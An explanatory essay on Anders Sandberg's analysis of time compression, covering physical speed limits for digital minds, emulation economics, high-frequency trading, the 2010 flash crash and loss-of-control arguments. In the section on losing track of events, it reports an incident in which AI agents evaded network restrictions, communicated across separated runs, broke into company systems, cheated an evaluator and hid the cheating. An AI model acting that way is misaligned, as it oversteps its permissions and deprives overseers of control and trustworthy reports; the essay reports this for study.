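# Anders Sandberg on time compression by very fast digital minds

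## What is time compression, and how fast could a digital mind run?

Time compression is a reduction in the clock time that a computation or other automated process takes to finish. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who works on the long-term future of technology, reviewed its causes and consequences in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019), a paper in the journal *Foresight*. In his earlier *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), he gave the example that a computer sorts a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour.

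Sandberg trained in computational neuroscience and spent years at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that researched threats to human survival. He wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). In 2025 he led *The technology futures and limits project* at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, so he keeps returning to the subject of the 2019 paper.

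The paper's title plays on the physicist Richard Feynman's famous lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). In the lecture, given in December 1959, Feynman argued that the laws of physics leave an enormous amount of unused space at small scales. He calculated that all the world's books would fit in a speck of dust at about 100 atoms per bit. He also imagined a powerful computer the size of the Pentagon and argued that faster computers would have to be smaller, because signals cannot travel faster than light and need time to cross the machine. Sandberg replaces room with time, and his equivalent of the unused space is the gap between the speed of present computers and the speed that physics permits.

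Sandberg had already discussed the subject in *Anders Sandberg on the Ethics of Time Compression in Computing* (2016), a podcast interview on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. This account of the paper is based on its abstract and the interview's list of topics.

Sandberg writes that processing has room to speed up because it runs far below its physical speed limit. Better algorithms may matter as much as faster hardware, but they are hard to predict, as is the point where their gains must end. Communication and sensing already run at the physical speed limit. Bandwidth will probably grow a good deal, allowing messages to carry more information, but they can't arrive much sooner.

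Sandberg then describes several ways speed is valuable. A faster mind gets more done, and it can deliver results while they are still useful, as a storm forecast is only before the storm. Being early also has value in itself, which came up in the interview's discussion of winner-takes-all markets. Speed also improves feedback, because a controller that measures and corrects more often can steer a process that a slower one could not control.

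Sandberg also describes dangers. People may lose control of changes they cannot track. Fast systems may interact to produce failures that nobody built into any one of them (systemic risk), and agents that have to work together may run at mismatched speeds, which he calls asynchrony. Speedups can widen inequality between agents, and competition can lead to neglect of safety. A fast decision may be no better than a slow one, because it may rest on little data. Sandberg expects governments to need new methods for managing technology that moves this fast.

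All of that is about computation in general, and the abstract does not mention minds. Related work on brain emulation, to which Sandberg has also contributed, covers the step from fast computing to fast thinking.

### Emulation and subjective time

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for the idea in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still uses the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may catch the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the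 diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Nobody has emulated a human brain or come close. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and existing human-scale computer models are feasibility tests with simplified neurons. The discussion below is therefore about what physics would allow.

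In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky suppose that an emulation could be sentient and ask what happens when someone moves it to a faster computer. If the emulation runs faster than a human brain by a speed-up factor s, its subjective time, the time it lives through, is objective time multiplied by s. At s = 1,000, one objective second is about 17 subjective minutes, so the emulation could finish the newspaper and send a few emails before a dropped coffee mug lands. At s = 1,000,000, a subjective year takes about 31 seconds.

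The two authors keep this apart from mistakes about time. A stimulant may make an hour seem longer without much changing the speed of the brain's basic operations, whereas the fast emulation really does carry out a thousand times as many steps. (They go on to ask what those extra minutes weigh morally.)

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's figure of a million has a physical basis. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. A machine the size of a brain could therefore send every signal a million times faster at only half the speed of light. Bostrom and Yudkowsky credit the neuron figures to Sandberg's work of 1999. That year he published *The physics of information processing superobjects*, a review of how physics limits the density, speed, size, heat and communication of very large computers.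 The economist Robin Hanson, who later made his own estimates of emulation speeds, announced the review in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (1999).

Some hardware already runs model neurons faster than biological ones. In the BrainScaleS machines, small analog circuits behave like neurons but run faster because of the properties of silicon. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) gives the first generation's speed as 1,000 to 10,000 times biological speed, with up to 180,000 neurons on a wafer. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) gives 1,000 times for the second generation. These model neurons are simple, and at 180,000 per wafer, the roughly 100 billion neurons of a human brain would fill more than half a million wafers.

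Ordinary digital machines did much worse on large networks, generally reaching real time at most, according to *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The bottleneck at that scale is the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes around 0.1 petaflops (10¹⁴ operations a second), which a single modern graphics chip can deliver. But it also takes one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip they name holds 288 gigabytes, so many chips must share the work. Sandberg does expect link bandwidth to improve.

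### Energy, heat and the speed of light

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd, a mechanical engineer at MIT, calculated an upper limit on how fast a computer can perform operations. A logical operation takes a bit from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a quantum system with average energy E, counted from its lowest state, needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds for such a change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) changes per second. Lloyd applied this limit to an "ultimate laptop" that computes with all the energy in a kilogram of matter, mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and found that it would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

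In *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* Lloyd compares the working state of his "ultimate laptop" to a thermonuclear explosion. A real laptop is some forty orders of magnitude slower, mostly because nearly all of its energy stays locked up as mass. It also uses huge numbers of electrons for each bit. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), every logic gate in a conventional computer moves millions of them.

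Sandberg's claim about headroom is right by a very large margin, but the margin is a poor guide to s because Lloyd's figure is a total over the whole machine. Dividing the energy among N gates makes each one run N times slower and leaves the total unchanged. A mind that thinks faster needs serial speed, where each step waits for the one before, and the ultimate laptop is much less impressive by that measure. Each of its bits can flip about 10²⁰ times a second, while light needs roughly a ten-billionth of a second to cross the machine. A bit therefore flips about ten billion times before a signal from the other side reaches it, which is why Lloyd calls the machine highly parallel.

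Another problem with reading the bound as a speed limit is that a quantum computer can in theory exceed it, as the physicist Stephen Jordan showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017). Jordan attaches a clock register to the computer and spreads the starting state over many neighbouring clock readings. The computation then advances like a broad wave packet that keeps overlapping with its previous position. The system passes through only about three fully distinct states, however many gates it applies, and the ratio of clock speed to energy grows in proportion to the number of gates. This is consistent with Margolus and Levitin's theorem, but it shows that each operation does not need a new distinct state. Jordan concludes that energy alone cannot cap computing speed, and that one must also assume limits on how densely information can be stored and how fast it can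 travel.

Heat is the next constraint. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg's 2016 paper gives 1.3 × 10⁻²¹, which is too low, and its cap of 1.6 × 10²² erasures a second for a 20-watt brain should be nearer 7 × 10²¹. A mind that runs s times faster erases s times as many bits per second of clock time, so its minimum power rises in proportion to s.

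Whether this matters depends on how much of the brain an emulation has to copy. Sandberg reports an estimate that a network of neurons loses about one bit per neuron per spike. For 100 billion neurons that each fire once a second, the Landauer minimum is then 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, and a millionfold speed-up raises it to a third of a milliwatt. If the emulation instead has to solve the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard detailed model of a nerve cell's electrical behaviour, at every synapse, it needs about 10²¹ operations a second on Sandberg's figures. With one erased bit per operation, the minimum is 3 watts in real time and 3 megawatts at s = 1,000,000. The two estimates differ by ten orders of magnitude. Choosing between them requires knowing which biological details a faithful emulation needs, which Zanichelli and colleagues list as unresolved.

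Landauer's minimum energy requirement applies only to erasure, and a computer can avoid most erasure by storing every intermediate result, copying out the answer and then running the whole computation backwards to its starting state. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the machine still has to use energy to obtain blank memory and correct errors.

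Heat limits the size of a computer, because the computer has to shed all the heat it makes. Sandberg works through this in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an undated blog post about planet-sized computers. Take a solid sphere of radius R that makes P watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface. The heat it makes grows with R³, but the heat it can radiate grows with R², so its radius can be at most 3σT⁴/P, where T is the surface temperature in kelvin and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, which Sandberg takes as a rough figure for processors, the largest possible radius is about 29 centimetres if the surface is at 3,600 kelvin, the temperature at which he expects any molecular material to melt. At 350 kelvin, which a present-day chip can stand, the limit is about 0.03 millimetres.

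By this formula, a sphere of a brain's volume radiates about 50 watts at 350 kelvin and less than 600 kilowatts even at 3,600 kelvin, but the detailed emulation would need 3 megawatts to run at s = 1,000,000. To avoid overheating, it would have to spread out, pump coolant through itself or compute reversibly. Pumping works, but the pipes take up volume, and in a large sphere the share left for computing shrinks in proportion to 1/R. Spreading out and adding pipes both lengthen the path that signals travel.

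Reversible computing requires a machine to run more slowly. In the scheme Sandberg considers, one that runs at 3% of full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat. A spherical computer limited to a radius of 470 metres at full speed can then have a radius of 470 kilometres. It does roughly 30 million times as much computing per second in total, though any single chain of steps runs at only 3% of full speed. So an owner who wants the most computation, and does not care when it arrives, should build large and run slowly. Sandberg and colleagues take this to its extreme with a civilization of software that could slow down or pause until the universe had cooled and erasing each bit took less energy. They put the gain at a factor of up to 10³⁰. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) responds to this argument.

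Signal delay also limits how large a fast computer can be. For all parts of a sphere to stay in step, a signal must cross its diameter within one cycle, so the radius R must be less than ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the cycle time. A processor with a one-nanosecond cycle must have a radius below 15 centimetres. A computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, a little smaller than the Earth, can manage about 25 cycles a second, compared with about 100 for neurons. That rate halves if each part has to send a request and wait for the answer.

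### Conversation between fast minds

The same arithmetic also applies to communication between minds. Suppose two emulations, each running s times faster than real time, talk by light signal, and each wants the other's answer to start arriving within 0.1 subjective seconds, about a human reaction time. That is 0.1/s seconds of real time. The signal has to travel both ways, so even if the other mind replies instantly, they can be at most c × 0.1/(2s) apart.

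| Speed-up factor s | One objective second holds | Greatest distance for conversation | Subjective wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 15,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 15 km | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.5 km | 22 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 15 m | 37 hours |

The distances overstate the practical range, since light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in empty space. At human speed, people can converse easily across nearly the whole planet. At a thousandfold speed-up the range shrinks to a city, and at a millionfold to a large room. For two emulations on opposite sides of the world at s = 1,000,000, communicating would be like exchanging letters. Faster processors wouldn't help, because every increase in s lengthens the wait they experience. They could shorten it only by moving closer together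 or slowing down.

In his post, Sandberg questions the inference people sometimes make that a very fast civilization would lose interest in the outside world because it would hardly seem to move. A large system can divide into clusters that stay in step internally and exchange messages with each other more slowly, and clusters can join into larger, still slower groups. Members might think a million times faster than people do, in groups a few metres across, but any decision that needed all of them would have to wait for signals to cross a planet. The civilization as a whole could therefore act at the pace of outside events.

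## Does faster thinking make an economy grow faster?

If outside events and slow signals hold back a large group of fast minds, the value of their speed depends on what they are doing. Only some of the four benefits of speed that Sandberg lists add to economic output.

The simplest effect is on productivity. A designer who works ten times as fast finishes ten designs in the time one used to take. But if running the designer at that speed also costs ten times as much, an employer could hire ten designers at ordinary speed for the same money, so output per dollar does not change.

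Getting results sooner helps only up to a point. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, expected fast machines that combine radar, optical and other signals to become invaluable for predicting the weather. Cutting the time it takes to compute tomorrow's forecast from 30 hours to three makes the forecast useful, but cutting it further to three seconds adds only three more hours of warning.

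There is also a limit to how much speed is useful in feedback. Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a controller should respond about as fast as the shortest natural period of the thing it controls. Human limbs, for example, swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are about the same. Faster reactions would sometimes help, but Hanson thinks they would take too many resources. A smaller body swings faster and so needs a faster mind. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, matches a mind running at 1,000 times human speed with a body about a millimetre tall.

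Early arrival is different because what counts is the lead over rivals, and there may be no speed at which a competitor can stop.

### What being first is worth

Sandberg discussed high-frequency trading, a well-measured case, in his interview on Philosophical Disquisitions. When the price of a share-index contract moves in Chicago, offers to trade related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. Traders race to accept these offers while whoever posted them races to cancel. Because everyone has the same public information, the fastest trader wins.

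Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, because they never change the list of open offers. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts. The messages covered the 350 largest British shares over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share at the same price at practically the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

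A share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically led by 5 to 10 microseconds, in which light travels at most three kilometres. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange slightly before the winner's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Six firms won 82% of all races.

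The small prizes add up to roughly £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues estimate about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They extrapolate from only nine weeks on one exchange, though their estimate leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, where similar races take place.

Most of this money is transferred to faster traders from those who post offers, who make up for the risk by offering everyone worse prices. The three economists estimate that a market design without such races would cut investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%. An example is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together. A lead of a few microseconds can therefore be worth billions to the winners without making the economy more productive.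 Other races are less wasteful. If a laboratory finishes a vaccine a year before its rivals, patients also benefit from having it a year earlier.

### The speed explosion

A much bigger claim is that faster minds would build faster computers, which would make the minds faster still. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the "speed explosion". His paper *The Singularity* (2010) quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which assumes that computing speed doubles with every two subjective years of design work.

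Suppose artificial designers start at human speed, and each doubling of their speed takes them two subjective years. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, converges on four years. After n doublings, the designers run 2ⁿ times as fast as people and are 4/2ⁿ calendar years from the limit. That is about a day and a half at a thousandfold speed-up and two minutes at a millionfold.

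Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the series before infinity, but thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect speeds far beyond human ones fairly soon. He holds that this speedup and an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design more intelligent machines, could each happen without the other. He also notes that Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

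Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Solomonoff, but the equations in Solomonoff's essay describe a growing number of machine researchers. The researchers need not think any faster. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both starting at 1. Solomonoff writes

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where R is yearly spending on machine researchers. He sets A so that a community of the original size doubles x every four years. More researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more researchers. With R = 0.1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price adds a tenth of the original community, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff says that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and he settles for a community at least 100 times larger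 by then. If he is right, extra minds could produce runaway progress without any increase in s.

Yudkowsky's series also depends on thinking being the only bottleneck. After ten doublings, the designers would need the next generation of chips designed and manufactured within 17 hours. Suppose, as an illustration, that each generation also spends three months in the factory. Each doubling then takes at least three months. The designers reach a thousandfold speed-up after about six and a half years and a millionfold after nine, but their speed never becomes infinite. It would still eventually grow sixteenfold every year, so the argument largely holds as long as the factory delay stays short and the doublings continue.

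In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post, Yudkowsky asks how much progress would slow if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had only computers from 1998. He thinks it is far from true that their rate of improvement would fall back to that of 1998. This suggests that much of chip design does not depend on the speed of the designers' computers. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the designers thought faster.

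A simple formula covers any project in which only part of the work speeds up. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project runs

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Take an imaginary ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. At s = 1,000 the thinking shrinks to just over three days, but the year of waiting remains, so the project runs only about 9.9 times faster. Raising s to a million would save only those three days. The table gives other illustrative cases.

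| Share of the work that is thinking | Whole project at s = 10 | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

The formula holds strictly only for a fixed way of working, which fast minds might change. They could reduce the time spent waiting by replacing some experiments with simulations, choosing the remaining ones better, or running many at once.

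### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson describes an economy in which emulations ("ems") do most of the work. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He reasons that a brain uses many slow cells at once, so hardware far faster than neurons could run it much faster before further speed became difficult. Beyond that range, each further increase would cost disproportionately more, up to a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Heat and signal delay could make costs start rising disproportionately at lower speeds.

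If thinking twice as fast costs twice as much, an employer needs a reason to choose one fast mind over several slow ones. Hanson's main reason is coordination. A single very fast emulation could write all the parts of a large program, or fill the top thousand management posts in a firm, without having to explain anything to colleagues. Solomonoff had made a similar point in an afterthought to his essay, where he said that one mind with the expertise of two people is better than two experts in a room. Hanson also expects people to pay for speed in negotiations and in races between projects, and for faster sleep and leisure so that workers spend less time away from their tasks.

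Slower minds also have advantages. One mind doing several jobs is probably less skilled at each than a specialist, and it loses time when it switches. Faster minds notice communication delays over shorter distances. Minds that frequently talk to each other need to run at the same speed, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster at standard levels roughly a factor of eight apart. He puts the typical speed at about 1,000 times human speed.

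Retired emulations could run much more slowly to save money, but only up to a point. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving an emulation's speed halves the computing it needs but leaves its memory needs about the same. Once memory is the main expense, slowing further saves little. Hanson's middle estimate is that this happens at a ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have lived about a year.

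Hanson thinks an economy of emulations could double every few weeks. But for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed (s = 1,000), three weeks last about 57 subjective years. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so the typical worker in Hanson's world would experience growth slower than 3% a year, while people outside would see extremely fast growth.

Hanson says the speed of the minds should not add much to the explosion in growth. This is partly explained by his assumption that the same hardware budget can run either one mind at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 minds at human speed. Both options supply the same number of hours of thought, though the single mind's hours may be more useful because it needs less coordination.

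Hanson attributes most of the faster growth to factories being able to make labour as fast as they make other capital. Today factories can make machines quickly, but a new worker takes about two decades to grow up, so there are too few people to use the extra machines. In a textbook model where capital earns a third of income, doubling capital alone raises output by about 26%, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Once workers are software, making more computers allows more workers to run, so capital and labour can grow together. Hanson adds smaller contributions from stronger competition and the greater importance of computers.

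This argument is stronger than the estimate of a few weeks. Hanson bases the estimate on how long present factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on the pattern of growth across only three eras (foraging, farming and industry), which is very little to extrapolate from. For the estimate to hold, mines and power stations would have to multiply as quickly as the factories they supply. Hanson also usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

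He also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. Other AI has advanced a long way, while human brain emulation has not. His point about labour still holds, because any software that can replace workers would have the same effect on growth.

### Evidence from 2026

Present AI systems have made some kinds of thinking much faster, so although they are not emulations, we can use them to test how far bottlenecks limit the gain. Software is a good place to look because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

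Developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code with all the tools together, from automatic completion to agents that work alone. The number of commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions ready for use) by only 30%. If faster writing of lines were the only change, then by the formula for partial speed-ups, writing them would be about a quarter of the work behind a release.

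Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work, such as reviewing changes, that must be done after code is written. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where zero means neither can replace the other. At that value, even unlimited automatic code gives a limited gain in finished software. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Either the extra apps are poor, or users have yet to find them. They left out software that companies write for their own use, and could assess quality only indirectly.

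Science has a similar problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation. Many of them work for Google, and the time savings are the scientists' own estimates. But Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a consistent pattern in the records of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and using AI mainly for those tasks does not speed up most laboratory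 work.

When results can also be checked quickly, faster thinking can speed up the whole process. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts larger early gains in formal and theoretical fields because software can verify proofs written in languages such as Lean. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, with a Lean version, that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and that formal verification took another 17 hours.

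That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The agents worked in parallel, and none worked for longer than 88 hours. A single agent would have had to run 10,000 times as fast to do as much thinking in that time. The proof fits Hanson's view that many minds can do the work of a much faster one, at least on a problem they can divide among themselves.

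## What goes wrong when machines act faster than people can respond?

People can check a finished proof when they have time, but by the time they check a fast process that trades shares or changes software, it has already had its effects. The dangers Sandberg describes (loss of control, systemic risk and asynchrony) all start from this difference, but they work in different ways and need different remedies.

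### Losing track of events

To control a process, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, choose a response and act before it is too late. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer also has the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome.

The faster a machine runs, the less time people have for each step of their response. While a supervisor sleeps for eight hours, an emulation at s = 1,000 lives through about 11 months. If it writes nonstop at a normal human pace in its own time, and people can read ten times as fast as a person writes, keeping up with that one emulation would take 100 people reading around the clock.

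In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different course, "filled with far more risks".

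People can also notice a problem long before they understand it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Speed was only part of the problem, because the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating.

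### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Systemic risk is different because people may understand each part well. The best-known example is the "flash crash", in which US share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of their summary.

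Investors were already nervous about European debt that day. By 2:30 p.m., the value of orders waiting to buy the E-Mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since early morning. At 2:32, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

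High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of trading volume, so it sold faster as trading increased. At that rate, 27,000 traded contracts would lead it to sell about 2,400 more, twelve times the number these traders had absorbed.

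By 2:45:28, orders to buy the E-Mini were below 1% of their level at the start of the day, and its price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and according to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price rose more than 40 points, or about 4%, in the next three minutes.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had systems that paused automatically after a sharp fall, so that staff could check whether the prices were errors. Some of these firms then left the market altogether, while their customers' orders kept arriving. The separate pauses left almost nobody to trade with in these markets, whereas a single pause that stopped everyone at once had steadied the E-Mini. Shares in the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble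 fell by about 36%, according to the SEC, and some shares traded at a penny or at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

There is some dispute about the cause. Many people blamed the fund company Waddell & Reed, which the regulators did not name. The company said it had not intentionally disrupted the market. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. This is compatible with the regulators' account, in which those traders added to a fall that had already begun.

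The crash was partly due to a design fault in the selling program, which ignored price. But it also depended on feedback that nobody had designed, between the program's volume rule and the traders' habit of passing contracts on. In a calmer market, the same program would probably have done much less damage.

### Crashes that last less than a second

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a preprint of *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for crashes and spikes too short for anyone to respond to. They searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and were made up of at least ten steps in the same direction. They found 18,520, more than ten per trading day across all the shares.

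A chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. The sizes of crashes and spikes lasting longer than a second fitted a power law, meaning that each doubling of size made an event rarer by the same factor. This pattern is common in slower markets. The fit broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds or spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. They infer that people influence prices on timescales longer than these, and that only machines do so on shorter ones.

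Their model suggests why machines alone might be less stable. In it, traders watch the last m price moves and choose from 2ᵐ⁺¹ distinct strategies. Very fast algorithms have to be simple, so m is small and there are fewer strategies than traders. Many traders then use the same strategy and buy or sell together. With 1,000 traders and m = 13, they have 16,384 strategies, and the model's formula gives price fluctuations a standard deviation of about 31 units. With m = 3, they have only 16 strategies, and the standard deviation is between 144 and 204 units.

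The match with human reaction times suggests that the absence of people caused the change, but does not prove it. Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, and that testing them may require data on who made each trade. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared different years of US data and found that liquidity is the dominant factor. When few orders are waiting, one large order can move a price many steps, even without a crowd of similar algorithms.

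### Processes that fall out of step

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster technology causes trouble because people and institutions do not speed up with it. If every process sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They imagine that the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happened on their actual dates, but that everyone was awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. That is about a tenth of a normal waking day, so people would have had as little time to think about each invention as if a century of technology had arrived in a decade.

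Institutions can be slow because their rules require it. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. It has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A faster laboratory would not have shortened that wait. Notice periods do, however, give outsiders time to prepare.

The same mismatch can arise between two stages of one job. A software team might be able to repair 20 security flaws a month, enough to keep up with the 20 that people usually find. If AI tools start finding 200 a month, the backlog grows by 180 a month. Each flaw stays open to attack until someone repairs it, however quickly AI found it.

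### Decisions that come too early

Sandberg warns that fast decisions may rest on little data, and this applies even when the decision-maker thinks well. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) gives the example of a social media post threatening to kill someone. Later posts might reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. A moderator who judges the first post immediately lacks this context because the later posts have not been written. Removing the post may also end the conversation before the explanation appears.

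Susser makes a related point about how often systems judge people. Credit histories used to build up over years. If software reassesses someone after every purchase, each misstep can hurt them immediately, and they have less time to notice a mistake and make up for it.

Running a mind faster multiplies its thinking but not its observations of the outside world. A doctor at s = 1,000 who watches a patient for a day has nearly three subjective years to think about one day of symptoms. The decision need not be worse, because the doctor can wait as long as an ordinary one would, see the same symptoms and think about them for longer. Fast thinking leads to decisions on less data only when something pushes the decision-maker to act early.

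Competition is one such pressure, and time compression can strengthen it. Suppose a product needs nine months of design and one month of safety testing, so that skipping the tests saves 10% of the time. If design becomes ten times faster while testing takes as long as before, the whole project lasts 1.9 months, and skipping the tests saves more than half of it. The same month of testing now uses up a much larger share of a firm's lead over its rivals.

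AI companies describe a similar bind. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow only itself, so one that pauses alone could lose its position without making the world safer.

### Can speed alone cost humanity control?

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, extends these worries to human survival. The argument has four premises:

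1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change reduces people's control over events, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people have a negligible part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human standards.

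The page compares this to driving. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it travels before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes cannot prevent every collision.

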